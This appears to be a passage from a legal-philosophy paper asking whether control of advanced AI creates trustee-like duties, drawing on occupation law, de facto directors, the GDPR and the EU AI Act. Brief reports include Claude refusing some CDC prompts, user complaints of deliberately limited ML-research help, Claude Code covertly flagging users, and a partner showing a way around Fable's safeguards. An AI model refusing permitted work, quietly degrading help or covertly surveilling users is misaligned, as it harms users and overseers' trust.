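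This distinction limits the analogy, because most occupying powers take territory for their own reasons and do not claim to act for the inhabitants. They resemble the thief in this respect, but they resemble Ashwell in that their duties begin as soon as they have control, before they have mistreated anyone, and in that they gain powers to administer what they hold. The trustee de son tort shows that a person can become a trustee without being appointed, but not that he can become one while openly acting for himself.

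A case from Cornwall, described by O'Hanlon (1999) in *Thursday Law Report*, comes closer. A woman died in 1972 without a will, and her house, Rose Cottage, should have gone to her three children. Her son William treated it as his own until he died in 1993. When one of his sisters claimed her third, the Court of Appeal ruled that William had held the cottage on trust for all three of them, because he had known that it was not his alone. He had a duty to his sisters even though he never claimed to be acting for them. But the court warned that many people who meddle with a dead person's property would not be trustees, and William had been entitled to a share of the cottage.

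A better analogy is company law's de facto director, a person who acts as a director without an appointment. *Mumtaz Properties Ltd, Re* (2011) concerned a family property company in liquidation. Zafar Ahmed had never been appointed a director and did not call himself one, but he negotiated with local authorities, dealt with suppliers and used a directors' loan account for personal expenses. The trial judge's summary of the law included the principle that "what matters is not what he called himself but what he did". The judge held him liable, together with his relatives, for the £205,000 that the family owed the company, and the Court of Appeal upheld the finding that he was a de facto director.

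The reasoning in such cases is close to the four premises. Lord Hope explained in an earlier case that liability falls on people who were in a position to prevent harm to the company's creditors. In *Mumtaz* the judge also rejected the family's evidence as self-serving. The family had held the company's records, which were missing, and the Court of Appeal said that people who run a company informally cannot use missing paperwork to escape liability. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it made Uganda disprove its responsibility for injuries in Ituri.

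Company law gives a person the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether he acted as a director or in some other capacity, whereas Ferraro would resolve doubts about consent to an occupation against the army. The difference makes sense, since an innocent employee could lose his savings if a court wrongly called him a director, while a state wrongly classed as an occupant mostly has to look after people for a time.

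### Is an occupant really a trustee?

A trustee owes the beneficiaries undivided loyalty and must avoid any position where his own interests, or a third party's, conflict with theirs. An occupying power has such a conflict from the first day, and occupation law lets it act in its own interests in ways a trustee could not. It may intern civilians without trial if its security makes this absolutely necessary, pass laws that protect its troops, and take over railways for its own transport.

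A defender of the analogy can argue that the duty of loyalty is less strict than it sounds. Edelman notes that a trust deed may allow trustees to profit from their position or to act despite a conflict of interest, and that trustees of commercial trusts almost always take a fee. He also suspects that "best interests" is too strong a standard, and proposes a narrower one: a fiduciary must consider the other person's interests and must not use a power for purposes foreign to it. The Hague Regulations might then serve as the trust deed, with military security as a permitted purpose.

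But somebody has to agree to the terms of a trust deed, usually the person who gives the property away. Governments wrote the terms of occupation, and most of them were thinking of their own armies as well as the inhabitants. If those terms permit whatever military necessity requires, we learn very little from calling the holder loyal.

It is also unclear who the beneficiary is. *The Origins of the Concept of Belligerent Occupation* (2010) describes the Hague rules as a delicate balance that protected both civilians and the interests of the ousted government. These can conflict: if an ousted dictator's laws barred women from most jobs, repealing those laws would help half the population but override their government. A trustee with several beneficiaries has to treat them even-handedly, but here one may be oppressing the other.

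It is more useful to ask which of a trustee's duties an occupying power has:

- **Preserving what it holds.** It clearly must, at least for public land and buildings.
- **Claiming no ownership.** This duty is also clear, and annexation does not end it.
- **Using its power for the beneficiaries.** It has this duty only in part, because it may put its own security first in many cases.
- **Accounting for what it does.** The duty is weak. An army must give receipts for the goods it requisitions, but the inhabitants rarely have a court where they can demand a full account. Iraq was a partial exception after 2003, since the Security Council required independent audits of the fund that held the country's oil revenue.

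An occupying power is a custodian with some of a trustee's duties, but it lacks the loyalty that many lawyers regard as the core of trusteeship. Its duties are still real, and they have to be quite specific because nobody can rely on a hostile army to work out in good faith what loyalty would require.

### Rewarding those who stay out

If control creates duties, a state can avoid them by never taking control. In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya but excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form". NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi's government by that autumn, and rival militias then took over much of the country. The states that had sent the aircraft owed Libyans none of the duties they would have owed as occupants if they had sent an army to keep order.

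Company law has the same weakness. In the UK Supreme Court's *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010), 42 companies had the same sole director, which was itself a company. Mr Holland was a director of that company and took all the important decisions. When the 42 companies became insolvent, the tax authority tried to recover unlawful dividends from him. The judges ruled by three to two that he was not a de facto director of the 42, because everything he did counted as work for the company that was their director. Lord Walker, dissenting, called this way of attributing his acts "the most arid formalism".

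Other judges have looked more closely at who was really in charge. Maitland Chambers' *In the Matter of UKLI Ltd; Secretary of State v Baljinder Chohan* (2013) summarises a case about banning an unfit manager from running companies. The judge reasoned that such bans would fail to protect the public if the person responsible could escape them by never accepting a formal appointment. In occupation law, the ability test and the doctrine of occupation by proxy similarly make it harder to hold power without appearing to.

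Neither would have covered the states that bombed Libya, because those states did not actually control it. The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that control is the *only* source of duties to a foreign population. Displacement is a better ground for duties here, because a state that destroys a government from the air has, like an occupier, removed a protector and may owe help with rebuilding, but it can hardly owe policing in cities it does not hold. Some reluctance to take control is also desirable, since few populations want a foreign army to govern them, however conscientiously.

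### Calling a usurper a trustee

Colonial governments also described themselves as trustees. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations called the well-being of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a sacred trust of civilisation, and gave the victors mandates to govern those peoples. *From Colonizers to Guardians* calls this system a form of "legalized imperialism". South Africa, which received Namibia under one of these mandates, later imposed apartheid there.

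In *From Trusteeship to Self-Determination and Back Again* (2009), the international lawyer Ralph Wilde places the Hague Regulations in the history of international trusteeship. He criticises that tradition for presenting foreign rule as a service to people who supposedly cannot govern themselves. Decolonisation was meant to end such reasoning, and in 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that lack of preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. In *Using the Master's Tools to Dismantle the Master's House* (2021), Wilde treats self-determination as a legal right of the Palestinians, and such a right does not lapse even if an occupying power governs well.

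People under occupation usually cannot protect themselves because a foreign army has disabled their institutions. The premise that people cannot protect themselves can sound like the Covenant, but colonial officials blamed the people's own backwardness. Incapacity caused by an army is a reason for the army to restore those institutions and leave, not to stay until the people have proved themselves.

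The law can also impose duties without approving of the holder. William's duty to his sisters gave him no better claim to Rose Cottage, and anyone who wrongly takes over a trust has to give the property back. The International Court of Justice applied this idea in 2024, when it advised that Israel had to end its unlawful presence in the Palestinian territories as rapidly as possible and still had an occupying power's duties there until it did.

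This answers the legal objection better than the political one. A government that feeds people and reopens schools looks more deserving, and it may use that appearance to gain time. It is therefore safer to speak of a holder's duties than to call the holder a trustee.

The fiduciary theory has the most difficulty, because it might seem to give a conscientious occupant a right to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises Fox-Decent as grounding a state's authority in its obligations to the people rather than in their consent. Rost adds that the arrangement must remain revocable, a condition occupation fails because the inhabitants cannot dismiss the army. The displacement view avoids the problem because it holds that the occupant owes duties for having pushed a government aside, and it can fully discharge them only by making room for one again.

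## What would count as control of advanced AI

Control of advanced AI is more scattered than control of an occupied town, where the army usually controls the roads, police stations and courts. One party may possess a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), while others own the computers it runs on, train and change it, decide who may use it, or have the power to shut it down. We need to know which of these powers amount to control before asking whether control of AI creates duties.

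### Who holds which power

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

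Anthropic had the weights throughout and could still retrain the models. Amazon supplied computers and was a major investor in Anthropic. It was also reportedly the partner that had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. The government did not have the weights and could not change the models, but its order kept them out of use for more than two weeks.

Ferraro's vertical sharing of authority, in which a mayor runs the town only because the commander allows it, describes part of this relationship. But a commander can also tell the mayor what to do. The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5, which is a narrower power than directing it. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had failed to make Anthropic drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude.

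The power to change a model is the hardest for outsiders to observe. In November 2026 users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesman, who replied that the company does not degrade such answers while a model is in use, but that it had limited some AI research skills when it trained Fable 5.2. A customer would notice only that the model was poor at certain tasks. Decisions about who may use a model can be almost as hard to see. *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* (Wright 2026) reports complaints that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, covertly flagged users who seemed to be in China, using clues such as their time zone.

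### The Pentagon's copies of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the government now calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results within a month.

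Anthropic won in California on 27 August. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in unusual detail what each side can do. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, or see what users ask the model. The two prohibitions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A delivered model also stays the same unless Anthropic trains a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving.

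The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk in new versions of Claude.

That narrower argument succeeded in Washington, where Anthropic had taken its other case directly to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the other designation. They relied on a statute that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch", and the two judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each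 time it trains a new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

They also noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. In one such incident in 2025, according to the California order, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but the incident shows that a developer can unintentionally limit what a public agency does, even without touching the agency's computers.

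The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Neither depends on Anthropic being able to access the Pentagon's copies. The statute in the California case covers only an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, which the judge took to mean covert acts. The Washington judges held that motive is irrelevant under the statute in their case, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The International Court of Justice treated Uganda's justifications in Congo in much the same way.

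The resemblance is limited because the American judges were deciding whether a customer could exclude a supplier, and their ruling placed no duty on Anthropic. The ruling may not stand. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to require deception and subversion, which would exclude a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

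The majority was right that whoever trains the next version has a power that the owner of today's copy lacks, since a leading model falls behind within months. But this influence over the Pentagon's use of AI seems too weak to call control. The department can reject a new version after testing it, keep the old one for a time, or buy from someone else. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, which is hard to reconcile with his public complaint that the company was claiming "veto power" over military operations (reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). But his department allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude from its systems, so replacing it was evidently not easy.

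### Weights that nobody can recall

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot publicly released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who downloaded them and has enough computers can now run the model, retrain it and let others use it. Moonshot cannot find all the copies or switch them off. It could attach conditions to a licence, but these would work only through the user's good faith or a lawsuit, as Anthropic's contract terms did at the Pentagon.

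While it still controlled the model, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. After publication, anyone with the skill and the computers could try to train the missing abilities back in.

Moonshot's loss of control is therefore more final than Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005, after which lawyers could still argue about whether the army could return and enforce its orders. Nobody took over control of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a whole, though thousands of people may each control a copy. A government could order the large data centres on its territory to stop running the model, but not those abroad, and it would have trouble finding private copies.

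| Power | Fable 5 in June 2026 | Claude on Pentagon systems | Kimi K3.1 Pro since 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing the weights | Anthropic | Anthropic; the department or its contractors have a deployed copy | Anyone who downloaded them |
| Owning the computers | Amazon, among others | The department, its contractors and cloud providers | Whoever runs a copy, or rents out computers for it |
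| Changing the model | Anthropic | Anthropic, by supplying a new version | Anyone, for their own copy |
| Deciding who may use it | Anthropic, subject to government orders | The department; Anthropic only by contract | Whoever runs a copy |
| Shutting it down | Anthropic, by choice or on government orders | The department | Nobody, for all copies at once |

Of these powers, changing the model and shutting it down come closest to control, because a party that can do both decides what the model does and whether it runs at all. Both usually require possessing the weights. Owning the computers gives less control, since a cloud company can cut off a customer but can't ordinarily change how that customer's model behaves.

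### The conditions of occupation, applied to a model

Ferraro's three conditions are that troops are present without consent, the local government cannot govern, and the occupier can govern in its place. These conditions concern inhabited territory, and some apply to an AI model better than others.

The ability to direct applies most readily to AI. Anthropic can retrain, restrict or withdraw Fable 5. Here too, testing for the ability to control seems better than testing for its exercise, which would overlook a company that could change its model at will but didn't interfere with how customers used it. This ability is imperfect because models can behave in ways their developers did not intend. An army whose orders the inhabitants often ignored might not be an occupying power, but a developer whose model often ignored its instructions could still turn the model off, as long as it had kept the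 only copies.

The requirement of troops on the ground needs adapting, and its nearest equivalent is having the weights on computers that one operates. A company can serve a model from a few data centres to users on every continent, so control at a distance is routine for AI, though Henry and Baudichau could only imagine it for territory. A developer's product can also be present where the developer has no control, as the Pentagon's copies show.

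The condition that others are unable to exert authority is not met if it requires the holder to have displaced an earlier authority, because nobody governed Fable 5 before Anthropic did. The condition can be restated as exclusivity, meaning that nobody else can direct the model in the holder's place. Fable 5 meets this version, but Kimi K3.1 Pro does not.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have comparable systems, so none of them controls advanced AI as a whole, but each can still control its own systems. Similarly, when two armies occupy neighbouring districts, each still has the duties of an occupier in its own district.

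But rivals do reduce a developer's control in practice. The people of Bunia could not exchange the Ugandan army for another one, whereas most of Anthropic's customers can move to OpenAI with some effort. A developer's power over people therefore depends on how easily they could do without its model, which varies between groups. A programmer can switch in an afternoon, but someone whose landlord or police force uses a model to screen people cannot switch at all, because the landlord or the police choose the model.

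The absence of consent is the least useful of the conditions. Customers accept Anthropic's terms, and the American government generally lets it operate. Hardly any AI company would meet the condition if a government's permission counts as consent, as it does for an invited army, while every company would meet it if everybody affected by a model had to agree. Occupation law uses consent to distinguish a hostile army from an ally, but no similar distinction exists between AI companies. It would be better to drop the condition from the test of who has control and consider consent later, when deciding what the holder may do.

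### Data protection law: who actually decides

European data protection law already separates the two questions. A company can be responsible for how it uses people's data even if they all agreed to that use.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the "controller", which Article 4(7) defines as whoever, alone or jointly with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Under Article 28(10), a processor that determines the purposes and means itself counts as a controller for that processing, whatever its contract calls it.

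European data protection authorities had reasoned similarly before the GDPR. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, had let the US Treasury obtain data about the banks' customers. SWIFT described itself as a processor acting for the banks, but in 2006 the authorities concluded that it was a controller, partly because it had decided for itself how to respond to the Treasury's demands.

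Someone can be a controller without having access to the data. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held a German education company jointly responsible for Facebook's processing of data about visitors to its Facebook page, although the company received only anonymous statistics. The company had helped to determine the processing by setting up the page and choosing which kinds of visitors the statistics should cover. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the court limited a clothing retailer's responsibility to the stages of processing it influenced. The retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, so it was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

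This stage-by-stage method suits AI because the powers over a model are also divided. Suppose a European hospital had the same arrangement with a developer as the Pentagon had with Anthropic. The hospital would be the controller when it used the model on patients' records, since it would decide why and how to use them. The developer would be the controller for any personal data it had chosen to train on. The developer's lack of access to the hospital's copy of the model would make joint responsibility for the patients' records hard to establish, but would not by itself rule it out.

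The GDPR test applies only to personal data, so it would not cover a model that helps someone attack a power station. It also depends on who decides the purposes, and the maker of a general-purpose tool leaves most of those decisions to others. The test is therefore more useful for identifying who is responsible for a particular use than who has power over the model.

### The EU AI Act: who becomes a provider

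The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its main duties on the "provider". Article 3(3) defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark.

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The original provider then generally stops being the provider of that system but has to cooperate with the new provider. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone most of them until December 2027.

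Under the rule on names, a company that presents an AI system as its own takes on a maker's duties, even if it changed nothing in the system. Under occupation law, by contrast, an army doesn't change its legal position by claiming to own the territory. The two rules are compatible because a claim can be enough to create a duty even if a disclaimer isn't enough to avoid one.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

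Under this rule, the party with a provider's duties for Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be the party that controls a given copy. Somebody who trained hacking skills back into a copy would probably need far less than a third of the original computing power, so they would not become the model's provider, despite holding nearly every power over that copy. Moonshot, if it offers the model in the EU, remains the provider even though it cannot recall the model. This is sensible because Moonshot created the risk and was the last party able to reduce it for every copy at once, but it means that Moonshot's duties rest on its decision to publish the model rather than on any control it has now.

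### Computing-power thresholds

Legislators have also treated the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its power. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of such models must assess and reduce that risk. California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

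The higher figure, 10^26 operations, is a poor test of whether a model is advanced. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Many had used considerably fewer. The company has since clarified that the count includes training after the initial stage, according to a forum post about the article, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

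A model below the Californian law's threshold is not a "frontier model", however capable it is, so its developer does not have to publish the transparency report required for each new frontier model. Anthropic itself may well be covered, because, as a reply to the post points out, a statement about "most" models is consistent with Fable and Mythos having exceeded the threshold. The EU's lower threshold will cover more of the models in question, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

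Some proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. The forum post raises the reasonable worry that if leading models need less computation than outsiders had assumed, more clusters are large enough and their owners are harder to monitor. Kaplan, however, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

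Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies should pace their progress partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss is a closer measure of ability than a count of operations. But it leaves out the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of their skill at tasks such as programming. Companies also rarely publish their loss figures.

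Neither measure identifies who has control. A count of operations is the same whether the weights are on Anthropic's servers, at the Pentagon or on the open internet. The count can help a regulator choose which models to examine, but the regulator would still need a factual test like the GDPR's to determine who controls them.

When deciding whether to designate a model, the European Commission also considers how widely businesses and individuals use it, which is a better indicator of power over people. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A modest model that most hospitals rely on may give its holder more power over people than a much larger one used only in a laboratory.

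## Should control of advanced AI bind its holder as a trustee?

A regulator that has worked out who controls a model still has to decide what that party owes, and to whom. In occupation law, control of territory creates duties whatever the holder claims to be. Applied to AI, the idea gives this argument:

1. Some party effectively controls an advanced AI system.
2. The people it affects cannot protect themselves from the system or get out of its reach.
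3. Whoever has such control owes those people duties, whatever title it claims.
4. Those duties are a trustee's: to preserve what it holds, use it for the beneficiaries, account for it and claim no ownership of it.

The argument that control of advanced AI makes its holder a trustee is pieced together from works that each support part of it. The philosopher Benjamin Lange comes closest in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which holds that developers owe fiduciary duties to people who use their AI assistants over long periods, but denies that control alone creates those duties. Under occupation law, control is enough to create duties only for armies, while Fox-Decent and Criddle's fiduciary theory concerns states and similar bodies. Rost asks whether a superintelligent AI could have legitimate authority over people, not what the owner of an AI owes them. Extending the argument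 from armies and states to AI companies is an inference from these works and needs its own defence.

One difficulty is that a company can control a model without having power over people, whereas an army that holds a town has power over everyone in it. The company has power over people only if they depend on the model, if others use it to make decisions about them, or if it could do them serious harm.

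Control of a dangerous thing can create duties without making the holder a trustee. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. He had to keep the water in or pay for the damage, but he did not hold the reservoir for his neighbour's benefit. Someone could therefore accept that control of advanced AI creates duties but deny that those duties are a trustee's.

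### Three holders of the same system

An AI model might schedule operations in most of a country's hospitals and also be good enough at hacking to disable their computers. The company that trained it might hold it as property, the government might have seized it for national security, or a criminal group might have stolen the weights, wiped the company's copies and taken over the service. In each case, the holder has the only copy of the model and can change it, choose its users and turn it off.

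The patients are equally exposed in all three cases, and the thieves owe them no less for having no right to the model. Whoever holds the model must not use it against the hospitals, must keep the weights away from others who might, and must give warning before ending the service. This comparison is the best support for the claim that control creates duties regardless of the holder's title.

The example gives much less support to the claim that these are a trustee's duties. The company may run the model for profit and sell it, which a trustee could not do for its own gain unless the terms of the trust allowed it. The company also owns its model, whereas an occupying power does not own the land it holds. The thieves' main duty is to give the model back, but until they do, they should keep the hospitals running, much as an unlawful occupant must look after the inhabitants until it leaves. Ownership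 therefore determines whether the holder may keep the system, but has little effect on what it owes the patients in the meantime.

The duty to preserve also fits badly. A state forest belongs to the people of the occupied country, so the army must keep it for them. The model does not belong to the patients, and if it proved dangerous, destroying it might be right. The holder should instead preserve the hospitals' ability to manage without the model, for instance by letting them keep their records in a form other software can read.

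### The titles that real holders claim

AI companies claim their models as property, and most add a public purpose:

- **OpenAI** wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Since October 2025 a non-profit foundation has controlled its business, which is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
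- **Anthropic** is also a public benefit corporation. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has the power to choose a majority of its directors.
- **Google DeepMind** describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but it belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company.
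- **The US government** relies on national security, and demands the right to put the models it buys to any lawful use.

OpenAI's charter almost explicitly describes the company as a trustee, but very few people could enforce that claim. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Generally, only shareholders with at least two per cent of the shares can sue over how the directors balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. Public officials have somewhat more influence. When OpenAI restructured, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. On those matters, this commitment is closer to a trustee's loyalty than what occupation law requires of an army.

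Anthropic's trust has real trustees, but they hold voting shares, not the models. The trust is also a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries.

If control creates duties whatever title the holder claims, these missions don't affect whether the duties exist. Alphabet would owe as much as Anthropic for the same degree of control. A mission could add duties if it amounted to a promise people could rely on, and Lange thinks something like a promise is essential.

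### Lange's objection

Lange accepts much of what the trustee argument assumes. Developers have continuing discretion over things that matter greatly to users, such as their mental health, judgment and time. Users cannot inspect the training data or see how the developer decides to revise an assistant. Over months, users tell the assistant more about themselves and arrange their work around it, so they come to rely on the developer's judgment.

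But in Lange's view, discretionary control over another person's central interests becomes a fiduciary relationship only through an undertaking, express or implied, to act in that person's interest, on which the person reasonably relies. Employers, for example, have that kind of control over employees but are not their fiduciaries. Edelman takes a similar view of private law, and Lange cites him.

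A developer gives this undertaking through design. An assistant built for advice or companionship presents itself as attentive to users and concerned for their interests, which invites them to rely on it. Disclaimers in the terms of service do not cancel the undertaking. Its strength depends on what the developer built the system for, how much personal disclosure the system invites and how long people are meant to use it. A companion app clearly qualifies, and so does a general-purpose assistant that someone has customised and used for months. A tool meant for a single session gives much weaker grounds for finding an undertaking.

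A developer that has given the undertaking owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and Lange interprets these strictly. A trustee who puts trust money into her own venture breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds. Likewise, a developer that lets its interest in keeping people engaged shape an assistant at their expense is disloyal even if nobody is harmed. It must remove the conflict of interest or keep it from influencing decisions that affect users. If it can do neither, it must give up the activity.

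Good faith limits even well-meant changes. Suppose a developer believes users would be better off if its assistant pushed back more often. It announces the change in advance and makes it, expecting to lose business. Lange still sees a breach, because the users never authorised the developer to reshape the assistant around its own view of what is good for them. The developer may make changes to comply with the law or protect third parties, if that is the real reason.

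On this account, the three imagined holders would not all owe the same duties. The company gave an undertaking when it designed a service for hospitals to rely on, though Lange's paper deals with individual users. A government that kept the service open on the same terms would probably give one too. Thieves who shut the service down and used the model only for hacking would have undertaken nothing, so they would owe no fiduciary duties, although they would be breaching other duties.

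Lange's example of the employer refutes the claim that control by itself makes the holder a trustee, but not the claim that control creates duties. Employers must keep their workplaces reasonably safe, largely because they control them, and they cannot escape that duty through an employment contract.

### People who never use the system

Lange's argument concerns people who choose to use an assistant. It leaves open what developers owe people who encounter one in a setting they did not choose, such as a workplace or an institution. It also leaves out people who never deal with the system. If a hacker uses a model to empty someone's bank account, the victim has never confided in the model or relied on its developer. On the undertaking view, the developer is not the victim's fiduciary.

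OpenAI's charter states a fiduciary duty to everyone, but it does not fill this gap. Lange also requires reasonable reliance, and a farmer in Malawi who has never heard of OpenAI does not rely on its charter. A company could also escape a duty of this kind by rewriting its mission.

Non-users have a better claim to the kind of duty the mill owner owed than to a trustee's loyalty. The holder of a dangerous model should test it, guard the weights, take reasonable steps to prevent its use in attacks, and pay for some of the damage if these precautions fail. These duties do not require loyalty, and a developer could not give non-users undivided loyalty anyway, because an assistant that negotiates a tenant's rent cannot also serve the landlord. Non-users need limits on what a developer may do to them to benefit its users.

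These duties do not answer an objection from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Rost discusses. Pettit holds that people are free only if no one has the *capacity* to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if it is never used. By that definition, a company that could cripple a country's hospitals dominates the patients even if it behaves perfectly. Rost applies the point to a superintelligent ruler, but it also holds for a human ruler or a company. Giving the holder more duties would not remove the domination unless the people affected could enforce those duties. The objection is strongest where people have no alternative to the model, since users who can easily switch to a rival already have some protection.

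### The dispute over information fiduciaries

Lawyers have already had a version of this argument about social media. In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries". These companies know a great deal about their users, who cannot see what happens to the information, and Balkin thought the law should hold the companies to duties like those of doctors and lawyers.

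Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen published the best-known criticism in 2019. As Lange summarises the objections, the companies have a structural conflict of interest, the duties would be hard to enforce at such a scale, and the fiduciary label might crowd out stronger measures. A company that sells advertising earns more when users stay longer, whether or not that is good for them, and its directors also answer to shareholders. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would come first. Even then, a company whose revenue depends on its users' attention would have a strong incentive to interpret that duty narrowly.

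Lange tries to keep what is sound in Balkin's proposal by narrowing it to assistants that people use over long periods. Lange also recommends changes inside companies, such as separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design what users experience. Yet the conflict of interest may be worse for AI than for a financial adviser, whose commission is separate from the advice. If a developer trains an assistant partly to keep people engaged, the conflict affects every answer. Lange admits that developers might adopt the recommended changes to appear compliant while leaving the conflict in place.

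The worry about crowding out stronger measures applies more strongly to the full trustee argument. A company that claims to hold AI in trust for humanity makes a much grander claim than one that promises to treat its customers loyally. Legislators who believed it might see less need to license the company or limit its size.

The European Union has adopted Balkin's idea in one small field. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, report that the EU's 2022 Data Governance Act requires data intermediaries, which help people manage who may use their data, to act in those people's best interests. An intermediary may use the data only to provide that help. This restriction removes a major conflict of interest instead of trusting the intermediary to resist it. A similar rule for a general-purpose AI company would be much harder to write, because the company's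 business has no single purpose.

### How AI differs from an occupied country

The most important difference is that no AI company has displaced a government. An occupant must act as caretaker largely because it has displaced the previous authority. Congress can still tax AI companies, regulate them or close them down, and in June 2026 a single order from the Commerce Department took Fable 5 out of use. Americans therefore have a government that can protect them, even if it acts slowly. People elsewhere have less protection. Kenya can forbid its banks to use an American model, but it cannot make the developer retrain the model or stop criminals abroad from using it against those banks. The case for duties based on control is therefore stronger for Kenyans than for Americans, although American law is less likely to protect Kenyans.

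Most holders of advanced AI are private companies. A state can raise taxes to feed an occupied population, but a company required to supply its model to everyone who needed it might go bankrupt. This is a reason to give companies duties of safety and fair procedure, and to leave most duties of provision to governments.

Competition is another problem. An AI company that spends six months on extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas an occupying army does not lose its district to a less scrupulous army by keeping the hospitals open. The risk of losing customers strengthens the case for binding all AI companies by a rule rather than relying on each one's conscience.

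It is also unclear whom a trustee of AI would serve. When beneficiaries' interests conflict, trust law imposes a duty of impartiality. According to Benthall and Shekman, this duty does not require a trustee to treat them all equally, only to keep self-interest and favouritism out of the decision. That works well enough for a family fund. But a security firm may want a model that finds flaws in software, while a small hospital with old computers would prefer that no such model existed, and the duty would allow a developer to decide for either.

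The lack of a court distinguishes control of advanced AI from occupation less than it seems to, because people under occupation seldom have one either. Congo waited nearly nineteen years after the last Ugandan troops left for the International Court of Justice to set its compensation. Courts can order the leading American AI companies to pay or to stop, but most people have no legal claim to bring against them. A legislature could create one.

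### Duties in proportion to control

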